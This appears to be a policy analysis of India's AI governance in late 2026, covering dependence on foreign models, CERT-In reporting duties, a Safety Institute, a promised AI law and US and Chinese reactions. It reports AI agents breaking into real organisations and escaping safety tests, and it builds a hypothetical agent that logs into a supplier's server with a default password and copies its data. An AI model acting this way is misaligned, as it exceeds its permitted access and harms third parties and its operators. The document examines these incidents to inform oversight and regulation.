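In June, Krishnan sought American assurances of continued access because the government was considering models such as Claude for its digital infrastructure and public services, according to *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*. He did not mention there that dependence also carries a second risk, since an Indian service built on a foreign model inherits the model's faults.

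Suppose a bank in Mumbai gives an AI agent access to its payment system. The bank can write the agent's instructions and limit what it can access, but it did not train the model and usually cannot retrain it. If the model tends to pursue its tasks recklessly, as Anthropic found Claude had done in security tests, the bank's agent may do so too. The provider may also replace the model with a new version, and then the bank can no longer rely on the tests it ran on the old one.

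Failures of frontier models can also affect Indians who don't use them. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (MK, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software components, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Developers worldwide build code from such libraries into their own products, so an agent that tampered with a popular component could damage even a crop-advice service that runs on a small domestic model.

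These incidents are rare. MK reports that Anthropic examined 141,006 evaluation runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations, or about one in 47,000. A busy company might run 47,000 agent tasks in a day. Comparing those tasks to the evaluation runs probably overstates the danger, because many of the incidents happened in tests that asked the models to hack something, which a bank's agent would not be doing.

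Chatterjee, in *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*, comes closest to making this objection outright. She reports that experts want stronger safeguards, testing and accountability in India as AI agents become able to do more than chatbots could. She also cites a warning from the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, that AI could enable cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation. The IT ministry was by then being asked about a pause, but the risks Sitharaman described would warrant safeguards with or without one.

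The ministry has a good reply on research. The objection is a reason to test agents and limit their permissions, and a pause on Indian research would do neither. A pause would also leave India more dependent on foreign models, since domestic ones are the main alternative. In the meantime, many Indian companies can reduce their exposure by choosing simpler tools. A service that reads out crop prices, for example, doesn't need an agent that can write attack software. According to Das, experts are advising many enterprises to use cheaper, less capable models for now.

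In November, officials were considering a more drastic remedy, which was to ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models. According to Business Standard, the defence sector was already developing "air-gapped" language models, which run on machines with no connection to outside networks. Isolation prevents a model from attacking outsiders over the internet and a foreign government from switching it off, but an agent could still delete the wrong files on the network where it works. A domestic model may also have had less safety testing than Claude, in which case its faults would be less well understood.

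The ministry's conclusion about research can still stand. But a focus on applications doesn't protect India from the problems of frontier AI, because those problems would reach the country mainly through applications.

### India may not stay behind the frontier

In June, Krishnan said that India "won't be second to anybody." He was launching Avataar's video model and, according to The Pioneer, answering people who say that model-making cannot succeed in India. He did not promise an Indian rival to Claude, but he was describing a country that means to compete in building models. BharatGen plans to reach a trillion parameters, and an adviser in the defence ministry has asked for a national roadmap for frontier models. Each success in catching up would weaken the government's argument, because it rests on India being behind.

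Foreign companies might train frontier models in India before Indian companies do. In October 2025, Google announced that it would spend $15 billion over five years on a gigawatt-scale AI data centre in Visakhapatnam, on the east coast. Companies can use such a site to serve customers, train models or both. If a foreign company trained a frontier model there, the training would take place under Indian law and use Indian electricity, and inspecting the site under an international agreement on pacing would probably require India's permission. The government would have to decide whether to give it, and "we are not at the frontier" would be a weak answer even if it were still true of Indian organisations.

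The ministry can reply that it was talking about September 2026. It is sensible for a government to change its position when the facts change, and no Indian developer will train a frontier model in the next year or two on the Mission's current budget. This is a fair defence of the answer, but a weaker argument for waiting to draft rules. Indian legislation is slow, as the fate of the Digital India Act shows, so a ministry that started drafting only once a domestic model had become dangerous would finish too late.

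The columnist Ajay Kumar has a proposal that would deal with this. In *Ahimsa against extinction* (Business Standard, 2026), he suggests that India set capability thresholds, with stricter requirements for testing, oversight and deployment at each higher level. Biosafety levels already work this way, requiring laboratories to take more precautions with more dangerous germs. Under such a system, a small speech model would face few requirements, while a developer releasing a highly autonomous agent would first have to provide much more evidence that it was safe.

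Ajay Kumar contrasts this with rules that sort AI systems mainly by how and where people use them. He imagines a customer-service system that becomes able to identify the organisation's mistakes and correct them by itself. Its official use has not changed, so a regulator who looks only at use would still class it as low-risk. He makes this point about the European Union's AI Act, though he acknowledges that the Act has separate obligations for general-purpose models. The point applies more strongly to India, where the ministry had chosen to regulate applications and not the technology.

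Thresholds would place little burden on Indian developers at present, because none of their models would come near the upper levels. If India also applied them to foreign models sold in the country, they would be useful immediately. But determining a model's level is difficult, because testers have to try hard to make it do dangerous things, which takes specialists, computing power and the developer's cooperation. Ajay Kumar therefore wants the Mission to invest in evaluation, security and adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The ₹20 crore that the government set aside for safety in 2024 would pay for little of this work.

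He also thinks ordinary rule-making is too slow for AI. He would give regulators delegated authority to act when new risks appear, as aviation authorities do when they discover a fault in a type of aircraft. This is sensible, but the authority would need limits. The ministry's short-lived advisory of March 2024 shows what can happen when officials act quickly without defined criteria.

### A large user base may give India unused influence

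Ajay Kumar agrees with the ministry that India lacks frontier capability and has more immediate needs, such as development and productivity, but unlike the ministry he concludes that India "cannot be a bystander". He sees danger both in superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and in two countries controlling it. He points out that India has 1.45 billion people, contributes nearly 17 per cent of the world's economic growth and carries weight among developing countries. He wants India to use that position to bring together countries outside the American and Chinese camps to share information and work on technical verification, and to press both powers to accept common principles.

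Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026), an opinion piece published three days before the briefing, likewise urges the government to use this opportunity. It argues that Indian legislation could shape AI safety in a way that helps India and sets an example for other emerging economies.

MK is more critical of the government's record. In September the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, met in New Delhi and issued a declaration that promised safety, international cooperation and access to AI. According to MK, it offered no restraint on frontier development, although Amodei and his rivals were calling for restraint that week. MK writes that the Modi government has built forums and missions around AI without publicly making "the harder case" that some technical progress may need to slow down. The article proposes talks with the United States and China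 on a temporary agreement with outside inspectors, capability thresholds that would trigger extra tests or a halt, and a fixed review date.

The best defense of the ministry is that India has less influence than its population suggests. A customer has leverage when losing it would hurt the supplier, and many Indian users bring in little money. In late 2025 OpenAI gave them a free year of its cheapest paid plan. India also wanted Washington to assure its access to frontier models, and the Trump administration opposed a halt. A public campaign for one might have lost India its standing as a "trusted partner". That risk may have mattered more to officials than anything they told PTI, though this is a guess about their motives.

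The ministry's argument is a good reply to anyone who wants India to demand a pause, but it is less convincing against more modest proposals. India could support independent evaluators inside frontier companies, or require test results before government departments buy a model, without asking anyone to stop training. American officials would find it awkward to object in principle because, as Krishnan observed in July, they had begun to regulate access to frontier models themselves. OpenAI's free offer also suggests that it values future Indian customers, even if its present ones pay little.

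India has an advantage here over Britain and the European Union because it belongs to one forum with China and negotiates with the United States about technology in another. This alone will not produce an agreement that neither power wants. But if both want one and distrust each other, a third country that talks to both can help with practical matters, such as where inspectors come from and what they may report. The government could have offered this help with little effort, without changing what it said about its own research.

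### Would a slowdown elsewhere help India catch up?

If American companies slowed down and Indian developers did not, the gap might shrink, but it would shrink less the more Indian progress depends on American progress. Indian developers build on foreign models and published research, and both come out more slowly when the frontier slows.

As a simple model, suppose that India's distance from the frontier, measured in years of full-speed frontier progress, is currently constant. Let *G* be the extra time that a slowdown gains, which Amodei hoped would be one or two years, and let *d* be the share of Indian progress that depends on the frontier. That share slows with the frontier, while the rest continues at its old speed. By the end of the slowdown, the gap has narrowed by (1 − *d*) × *G*.

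| Share of Indian progress that depends on the frontier | Gap closed if the slowdown gains one year | Gap closed if it gains two years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 24 months |
| Half | 6 months | 12 months |
| Four-fifths | About 2 months | About 5 months |
| All | None | None |

Nobody has measured the share, and it will vary by field. For general-purpose language models it is probably high, because Indian teams have few researchers who can develop new methods. For speech in smaller Indian languages it may be quite low, since progress there depends on recordings that nobody abroad is collecting. Assuming a constant gap may also be too optimistic about India's position. If its developers are falling further behind, a slowdown might only stop the gap from growing. In either case India should not expect a slowdown to bring it to the frontier, so the possibility of catching up is a weak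 reason to support one.

MK, who supports a pause, has the opposite fear, that without wider access to AI it would "merely freeze the existing hierarchy". Whether this happens depends on the rules. A speed limit on self-improvement, like the one Amodei proposed, would restrict the leaders but not Indian developers. A common ceiling on capability would even let latecomers eventually catch up, because the leaders would have to stop there. The hierarchy would freeze if governments licensed only existing developers or restricted exports of chips and models to everyone else.

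India has objected to this kind of rule before. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised as nuclear-weapon states only the countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, and barred all other members from acquiring one. India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory, and it is still not a member. It would probably object for the same reason to an AI agreement that let today's leaders keep their most capable models but barred newcomers from building similar ones, even if the agreement made AI safer.

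That gives India a reason to join the negotiations early, while governments are still choosing between speed limits, ceilings and licences. In MK's proposal, India would ask for wider access, public-interest computing and local-language systems in return for its support. Wider access would be the hardest to get, because the United States had restricted access to its best models that summer on security grounds. The United States could more easily provide computing power and help with Indian languages, since neither requires handing over a dangerous model.

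## India's safeguards, from incident reporting to a promised AI law, September to December 2026

### The reporting duty of 2022

IT ministry sources turned down a pause on 21 September and said that "an obligation to report exists" for AI agents that go beyond their intended tasks, according to Business Standard. The obligation comes from an order that CERT-In issued on 28 April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the drafters almost certainly weren't thinking of autonomous agents.

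CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) apply to service providers, intermediaries (platforms and other companies that carry or store other people's data), data centres, companies and government organisations. Each must report a listed incident within six hours of noticing it or being told about it. Each must also keep logs of all its computer systems for a rolling 180 days, store them in India and hand them over with the report. Failure to comply can bring up to a year in prison, a fine or both under the IT Act.

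CERT-In listed 20 types of incident. Some are broad, such as unauthorised access to computer systems or data, and others are specific, such as fake mobile apps. The last item covers attacks and "malicious/suspicious activities" that affect AI and machine-learning systems. The item before it has almost the same wording for blockchain, drones and 3D printing. In both, the technology is the target, and no item describes an intrusion by an AI system.

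The duty to report an incident does not depend on its severity or on whether it caused harm, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. A company that notices a fake copy of its own app may have to report it within six hours. This helps the ministry's claim, because an AI agent's unintended access to a system could be reportable even if it did no damage.

The six-hour rule was still in force in May 2026, when CERT-In published a blueprint for defending against attackers who use AI to find vulnerabilities. According to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2026), CERT-In repeated the rule in the blueprint and recommended that organisations keep an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the components in their AI systems.

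### An agent in another firm's database

Suppose a logistics company in Pune uses an AI agent to match invoices with deliveries. The agent runs on an American frontier model, which the company uses through a cloud provider. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, the agent is missing a delivery record. It finds that a supplier's server still accepts the factory-set password. With no instructions for or against doing so, it logs in and copies the order database.

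At 10 a.m. on Wednesday an engineer at the logistics company reads the agent's log and sees what happened. At noon she phones the supplier.

The supplier clearly has to report the intrusion, because CERT-In's wording covers unauthorised access to data by either a person or a program. Its six hours start with the phone call, so it has to report by 6 p.m. If the engineer hadn't phoned and the supplier hadn't noticed the intrusion itself, it would not have had to report anything.

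The logistics company's duty is harder to determine. Read literally, the directions require any company to report a listed incident that it notices, even on someone else's systems, so its report is due by 4 p.m. But its lawyers could argue that CERT-In meant only victims to report, because the purpose of reporting is to help an organisation under attack and to warn others. They would have a strong motive to argue this, because the report might be used against their client under the IT Act, which makes unauthorised access grounds for compensation and, if it was dishonest or fraudulent, a crime. The literal reading seems the better one, and the ministry's claim depends on it, at least for cases in which the victim never notices. But courts tend to read rules narrowly when breaking them can lead to prison, so a company could not be sure.

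The model's developer might see only ordinary requests. If its monitoring did detect the intrusion, the developer could well count as a service provider. CERT-In did not specify whether a foreign firm must report what an Indian customer's agent has done to a third company.

| Organisation | Probable duty | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier whose server the agent entered | Report by 6 p.m. on Wednesday | None, once it knows |
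| Logistics company that ran the agent | Report by 4 p.m. on Wednesday | Whether the duty extends to incidents on another firm's systems |
| American developer of the model | Report within six hours of noticing | Whether the directions reach a foreign firm in this position |
| Cloud provider | Report within six hours of noticing | Whether it could tell the intrusion from normal traffic |

It is unclear what counts as "noticing." The agent's log recorded the login at 2 a.m. on Monday, but the engineer didn't read it until 56 hours later. If monitoring software had sent an alert that nobody opened, CERT-In might say the company noticed on Monday, and the company would surely disagree.

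With small changes, the incident in the story would no longer fit the list. If the agent stayed inside the logistics company's network and deleted the company's backups, using a password the company had given it, it would still have gone beyond its task, which is what the journalists had asked about. But it would have had permission to be there, so this would not be unauthorised access in the usual sense. CERT-In would have to treat the deletion as a "suspicious activity" affecting an AI application, which requires a very broad reading of the last item on the list.

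A failed attempt may not count as a reportable incident either, since CERT-In listed scanning and probing only for critical systems. A student who runs the same agent at home isn't one of the organisations required to report.

The ministry's claim is therefore right about a typical break-in that the victim discovers, but doubtful in many other cases. CERT-In could remove most of the doubt by adding an item for AI systems that act outside their instructions and stating that whoever runs the system must report.

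### Who would learn from the report

The supplier might have to notify other bodies as well as CERT-In. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, lists the Data Protection Board and the centre that protects India's critical information infrastructure as recipients of such notifications (Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya, 2026). CERT-In gives each report a tracking number, analyses the incident and advises on containing it.

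This procedure suits a stolen password, because the immediate problem is over once the supplier has changed it. It suits the agent's behaviour less well, because other companies may be running the same model with similar instructions. They would want to know which version it was, what the agent had permission to do and whether it gave any reason for logging in. Under the directions, CERT-In can order an organisation to supply information for incident response or prevention, in whatever format and by whatever deadline it sets. But nobody has to disclose the agent's instructions unless asked, and CERT-In did not specify whether the logs that companies must keep for 180 days include the agent's record of its reasoning.

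CeRAI, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, views the system less favourably than the ministry does. It thinks India has no enforcement agency for AI incidents comparable to CERT-In, and it proposes an independent ombudsman to oversee them. It also wants developers to use reported incidents to recalibrate their models. Its proposal covers harms beyond cyber incidents, such as a crop-advice service consistently recommending the wrong pesticide. CERT-In's directions do not apply in that case because there is no security breach.

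A new body would take years to build expertise, though, and India would then have two agencies investigating the same agent. For break-ins, giving CERT-In better questions to ask seems simpler. An ombudsman makes more sense for cases like the pesticide one, where the farmers harmed have no security department and wouldn't know whom to call.

### CERT-In's measures before and after the briefing

CERT-In had been worried about frontier AI for months before journalists asked the ministry about a pause. Besides the May blueprint, it had issued an advisory on "Frontier AI-Driven Cyber Risks" in April and guidelines in June that required technology suppliers to adopt AI-assisted security testing and continuous monitoring. In June and July it ran ten exercises on the same threat for 1,470 people from 345 organisations, including banks, hospitals and power companies. Jitin Prasada listed these measures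 in the July reply to the Lok Sabha that webindia123 reported. Much of this was advice, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that frontier models were a problem only for the countries that built them.

At the September briefing, the sources said the ministry was already tightening the "norms, timeframe and content" of incident reports. CERT-In issued two documents over the next seven weeks.

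The first was a warning on 15 October about AI agents that had broken into companies' systems. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) explains that some of the agents had got out of AI companies' safety tests, while criminals were running others. Both kinds exploited old, well-known security gaps. Indian companies were among the victims. Madhyamam's *CERT-In issues 'critical' alert as AI agents access 'confidential' data of Indian firms* (2026), a report in Malayalam, describes agents entering their live systems and accessing confidential information without permission.

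CERT-In, the ministry's own agency, warned that AI agents had got into Indian firms less than four weeks after ministry sources had said that the issue was with frontier models. The logistics company case is invented, but an agent entering a stranger's system through a weak password is much like what CERT-In described.

Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) reports that, according to CERT-In, most of the targeted companies did not know their networks had been breached. The six-hour reporting limit starts when a company notices a breach, so it never started for them, and cutting it to three hours would have made no difference. Of the changes the ministry promised, a shorter limit would therefore achieve the least. It might also do harm by giving engineers less time to find out what an agent had done before they had to describe it. Requiring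 operators to review their agents' actions regularly would achieve more, because an operator has a record of the intrusion even when the victim does not.

On 5 November newspapers reported the second document, a set of guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) reports that CERT-In sorts systems into four tiers of risk and doesn't exempt start-ups or small firms from the requirements for high-risk and critical systems. The rule is sensible because insecure software from a small supplier can endanger a hospital's patients as much as software from a large one. But it puts the cost on the companies that build applications, the part of the industry the government is relying on.

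The legal force of the guidelines is uncertain. CERT-In did not state their legal basis, when they would apply or what would happen to organisations that ignored them. Its 2022 directions specify a section of the IT Act, a starting date and a penalty. Until CERT-In supplies the same details for audits, companies will probably treat the guidelines as good practice, and those that most need an audit are less likely than others to volunteer for one.

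Advisories and guidelines of this kind cannot amend the directions. No newspaper appears to have reported a new deadline or a new list of incidents by early December, so the promised tightening seems to have produced more advice without changing the reporting duty.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

CERT-In deals with incidents after they happen, while the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which Vaishnaw announced in January 2025, is responsible for testing models beforehand. The institute follows a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small central office commissions work from universities and other partners. Britain's institute, by contrast, employs a large technical staff of its own. India's design is cheap and uses existing expertise, but most of the people who would have to test a dangerous model at short notice work for other employers and have other duties.

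The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) assign the institute research, standards drafting and safety testing. It belongs to the IndiaAI Mission's "Safe and Trusted AI" programme, whose projects cover deepfake detection, privacy, bias and risk assessment, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Researchers can do all of this without help from a frontier developer. A detector for cloned voices is also likely to be useful to many Indians straight away, because fraudsters can now imitate a relative on the phone.

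The institute has no separate line in the budget that the ministry gave Parliament, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026). The Mission set aside ₹102.69 crore for its overheads and contingencies, about five times the ₹20 crore for the whole safety programme.

The institute can run only some kinds of tests on foreign frontier models. Like anyone with an account, it can already send questions to a public model and measure, for example, how often it gives dangerous medical advice in Tamil, which few testers abroad would think of doing.

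Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow much deeper tests, and the institute could afford to run them. A model with a trillion parameters fits on about 16 H100 chips if testers store each parameter in 8 bits. At the Mission's rate of roughly ₹140 per chip per hour, running those chips for a year would cost about ₹2 crore, a tenth of the safety programme's five-year budget. Using idle chips from the national scheme could lower the cost. The institute is more likely to be short of people who know how to draw out a model's capabilities than of money.

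The most powerful closed models are harder to test. To find out whether one could help build a weapon or escape its test environment, testers want access before release and a version without the usual safeguards, which only the developer can provide. In the summer of 2026 the Indian government was still asking for access to Mythos for its own cyber defence, and American officials had shown that they could cut off foreign users overnight. Britain's institute, which has far more staff and money than India's, did not get to test Mythos 5.1, so India's should probably not plan on better access.

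Indian law may already offer a partial remedy. CERT-In can order service providers to give it information or assistance for preventing cyber incidents, a power that the Safety Institute lacks. If the two worked together, CERT-In could ask a foreign developer for its security test results before an Indian bank connected the developer's model to its payment system, and the institute could judge whether the tests were adequate. An American company might refuse, or its government might forbid it to answer, but the bank would still want to know that the company had refused.

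### From "not required" to a promised law

In December 2025 the government indicated twice within a week that it had no immediate plans for an AI law. *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* (Rohit Singh, 2025) reports that Krishnan said a standalone law was unlikely at that stage. On 19 December Prasada told the Rajya Sabha, Parliament's upper house, that a new "horizontal" law, one that applies across all sectors, was not required "at this stage" because existing laws and sector regulators would be enough.

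In the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), the official summary of that statement, the government promises restrictions on high-risk systems in the headline but then explains that the Guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies. A law would have to resolve this tension. A regulator could still stop a dangerous medical device under medical law, for example, but nobody would restrict an AI agent that no sector regulator considers its responsibility.

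The government changed its position well before anyone asked about a pause. On 3 July 2026 Krishnan said that he and Vaishnaw had both said publicly that they would look at AI regulation "when the time is right", and he added that "it appears that the time is getting right". According to The Pioneer, he thought that existing rules had been adequate for early problems such as deepfakes, but that "now, probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation". *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Rakesh Kumar, 2026) reports that he said much the same about cybersecurity. Krishnan gave no date, because officials can only prepare a draft and politicians decide the rest.

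On 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI, Vaishnaw said he would ask his ministry for a consultation paper within a month, with safety as its most important subject. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) lists the other topics: deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders, skills and making sure no section of society is left behind. The paper would form the basis for later regulations, according to *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026).

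Almost everything on this list concerns how people use AI and how it affects them. Vaishnaw spoke of "safety related to AI use". He did not list the training of frontier models, which had caused the alarm in September, although cybersecurity would cover some of the same dangers.

He also said that law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed a "techno-legal" solution. The government uses this term to mean combining a legal duty with a technical tool that makes the duty practicable. For example, a rule that platforms must label synthetic video works only if software can recognise it, so the government is paying universities to build deepfake detectors. The equivalent for agents might be a tamper-proof record of what an agent did, along with permissions that the agent cannot change by itself. Such tools exist in simple forms, and an Indian law could require them without deciding whether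 a model counts as frontier.

Vaishnaw's other theme was that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility". This is reasonable in that AI companies know their own systems best. But the summer's break-ins all happened during tests that those companies had set up, and the firms that were broken into had no say in the tests. If industry is to have primary responsibility, the law has to specify who checks that companies are meeting it and who pays when they don't.

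On 23 October, at a summit in New Delhi, Vaishnaw went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) contrasts this with the statement of December 2025 and notes that he did not explain what had changed. The consultation paper was now due in "the coming weeks", with no specific date. Vaishnaw named sectors such as banking and insurance as rapid adopters but set out no draft obligations for them.

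In the same speech he urged the countries with the world's top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. He may well have counted India among them. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology cites a Stanford University ranking that puts India fourth, after the United States, China and Britain. Skills, research papers and investment raise a country's place in such rankings, so it can come fourth without a frontier laboratory. Still, it is awkward for a government to claim a place among the leaders in discussions of shared principles while saying it is far behind when asked about a pause.

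### Domestic models in critical sectors

While the consultation paper was pending, officials were also considering a safeguard that would push critical sectors under government control, such as defence and aerospace, towards domestic models and agents. Senior officials, whom Business Standard did not name, described the plan on 9 November. One said it could include asking critical central and state departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely.

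They said they wanted to strengthen Indian capabilities and reduce dependence on foreign technology. The American cut-off in June explains the concern about dependence. The aim of strengthening Indian capabilities is closer to industrial policy, since the government has paid for 20 models and wants customers for them.

The plan was further along in defence than elsewhere. Officials had already asked the sector to review how it could use models from the IndiaAI Mission, and were talking to the developers about expanding the models' capabilities. For other departments, an official said only that the government was "likely" to act.

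A complete ban would also conflict with the government's own needs. CERT-In had wanted Mythos because its substitutes were weaker at finding vulnerabilities. If defenders of critical networks had to give up foreign frontier models, they would face criminals who still used them. The ministry could avoid this by distinguishing between tasks. A foreign model can safely look for flaws in open-source code, which is already public, and a domestic model on an isolated machine can handle secret files. An instruction to avoid foreign models "completely" could leave departments less secure.

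Government purchasing could improve safety more than a preference based on nationality would. Vaishnaw said on 8 October that departments would buy AI from a panel of selected companies, which would compete for individual tenders. The ministry could admit only companies that agree to be audited, to limit what their agents may do and to report the agents' mistakes. This would need no new law, and the same conditions could apply to Sarvam's models and to services built on Claude.

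### The consultation paper that did not arrive

The month that Vaishnaw had allowed for the paper ended on 8 November. By 6 December it had still not appeared, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, Hindustan Times reported. The newspaper added that the delay came amid global concern about AI and encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced in a joint statement that they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found in cryptography. Banking, digital payments and most government websites rely on encryption, so MeitY had some reason to review its draft, which included a chapter on cybersecurity. It is unclear whether this was the development MeitY meant.

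These safeguards are consistent with India's refusal to pause. A pause would restrict the training of models, while the proposals of October and November concern the companies and departments that use them. The government can let Sarvam train any model and still require the logistics company in Pune to control its agent. At the September briefing, the sources rejected a pause and promised stricter incident reporting in the same conversation. The government did reverse its position on legislation, but Krishnan had announced that in July, when the call for a slowdown was still a petition to the American government.

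The delay does undermine one of the reasons the sources gave, that the trouble with frontier models was a matter for those developing them. By December, progress in those models was setting the timetable for India's rules on AI use. If new capabilities developed in California can force MeitY to rewrite its rules before the public has seen a first draft, India has an interest in how fast those capabilities arrive, whether or not it trains such models itself. Slower frontier development would have given more time to MeitY's drafters and to the companies that had not noticed an agent in their networks.

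The ministry's reason for waiting is also likely to recur. Frontier developers were releasing new models every few weeks in the autumn of 2026, so any draft would have been slightly out of date when it appeared. That would be a serious problem for a statute, which Parliament cannot amend every month, but much less of one for a consultation paper, which collects comments before the government commits itself. MeitY could have published the parts on deepfakes, audits and incident reporting on time and added a chapter on advanced models later.

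## How the United States and China answered the calls

Companies in the United States and China train nearly all frontier models, so how quickly new frontier capabilities reach India depends mainly on those two countries' governments. President Donald Trump rejected the calls to slow down two days after Amodei published his essay, and China's foreign ministry criticised them the same day. Yet before the end of September, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to warn each other of serious incidents.

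### Trump's refusal

Sam Altman tried to flatter Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, by telling Fortune that they could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety. But on 14 September Trump wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) also describes a telephone call from Trump to Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was speaking on stage. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience that whatever Amodei had said "won't stop our progress".

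When Trump met Xi later that month, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. But prosecutors mostly act after somebody has broken a law, while people worried about losing control of AI want to prevent the first serious failure.

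The Justice Department also enforces antitrust law, which lets a company slow down alone but makes an agreement with its rivals legally risky. In *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026), Altman hints that the companies were already discussing a coordinated slowdown. Trump left the rules unchanged, so it remained harder for the companies to slow down together than to keep racing.

His argument about China does apply to the early stages of Amodei's plan, in which companies in democracies would slow down before China had agreed to anything. Amodei answered that the United States should keep its lead through controls on chip exports and use part of that lead to work on safety. Whether this would work depends on the size of the lead, and people disagree about that. Boris Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, told Forlini that the gap between Chinese models and the frontier was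 shrinking. In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own supply of AI chips. Both could be right, since Chinese developers can make good models with worse chips. But a longer lead would give American companies more time to work on safety, so it is a poor reason to refuse any slowdown.

As a second reason for staying ahead, Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Stronger models do help defenders find security holes, which is why CERT-In wanted Mythos. However, the break-ins that alarmed people in July involved American models, and a longer lead over China would not protect against those.

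David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said to stop pretending that the people calling for a slowdown had a "purely altruistic" motive. He called their proposal regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that protect it from competitors. Like Trent's and Karpf's objections, this is a reason for someone other than the companies to write the rules.

The administration had already added one kind of guardrail, restricting access to finished models on security grounds. In June it stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's best models, and it later decided who could use one of OpenAI's. But it was unwilling to limit how fast companies built new models. For India this is close to the worst combination, because capabilities would keep advancing at full speed while Indian defenders could suddenly lose access to them.

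### Three proposals in Congress

Some members of Congress wanted to go further than the president. By 4 December they had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which the AI policy publication Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law.

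Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding. It would let the government block a dangerous model, but in its revised form it sets no binding federal safety standards. A developer might not know what it had to achieve until the regulator objected.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The company would have to wait for approval, instead of the government having to find grounds to block the release. But approval at release comes late for the danger that worries Amodei most, because a company can use a model internally to build a better one without ever releasing it.

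Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face would have been an obvious claimant under the liability rule in July. Whether the draft covers victims abroad would matter to Indian companies whose systems AI agents had entered.

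Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. In September 2026 Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, and on that timeline the strongest of the three proposals would arrive too late. Trump could also veto any of them, and supporters would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

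### What Chinese officials said

On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hinder sound global AI governance. Many reports treated this as a rejection of a slowdown, and White reports that he also said China had no plans to slow its AI development. But according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), he was answering a question about Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage in AI would threaten American security. So at least part of Guo's complaint was about how Amodei had described China, and his words do not rule out an agreement that does not treat China as the threat.

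Other Chinese officials took the risks of AI seriously. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party through cyberattacks and biased information. He also raised its effect on military competition. Chen's job is to protect the party, so his fears differ from those of alignment researchers, though both worry about cyberattacks. A government can still want limits on AI for its own reasons.

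Xi emphasised access. At the BRICS summit in New Delhi, held as the companies' warnings spread, he said China would look to develop a shared cloud platform on which members could develop AI and train models. The platform would most help countries with few chips of their own. India would gain less because it has thousands of idle chips and a greater shortage of experienced researchers and of text in its own languages. Using the platform would also make India rely on Chinese infrastructure while it is trying to reduce its dependence on American models.

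Paul Triolo, who works on technology policy at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini before the leaders met that Xi wanted a "serious dialogue on frontier AI model safety". He thought an agreement was still far off because the two countries had not settled basic matters such as the role of government, which models to test and how to test them. George Chen of The Asia Group, another advisory firm, said Xi was unhappy with American attempts to contain Chinese technology and would follow his own agenda.

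### The case that the callers want to protect their lead

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, made the fullest version of the argument about motives on 18 September. Its reporters first compared what the companies said with what they did. Anthropic was preparing to raise $100 billion by selling shares, and Amodei published his essay the day after those plans became known. The company had also signed up for enormous amounts of computing power:

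| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | More than $100 billion over ten years |
| Nscale | $45 billion |
| Lambda | $35 billion |
| SpaceX | About $1.25 billion a month |

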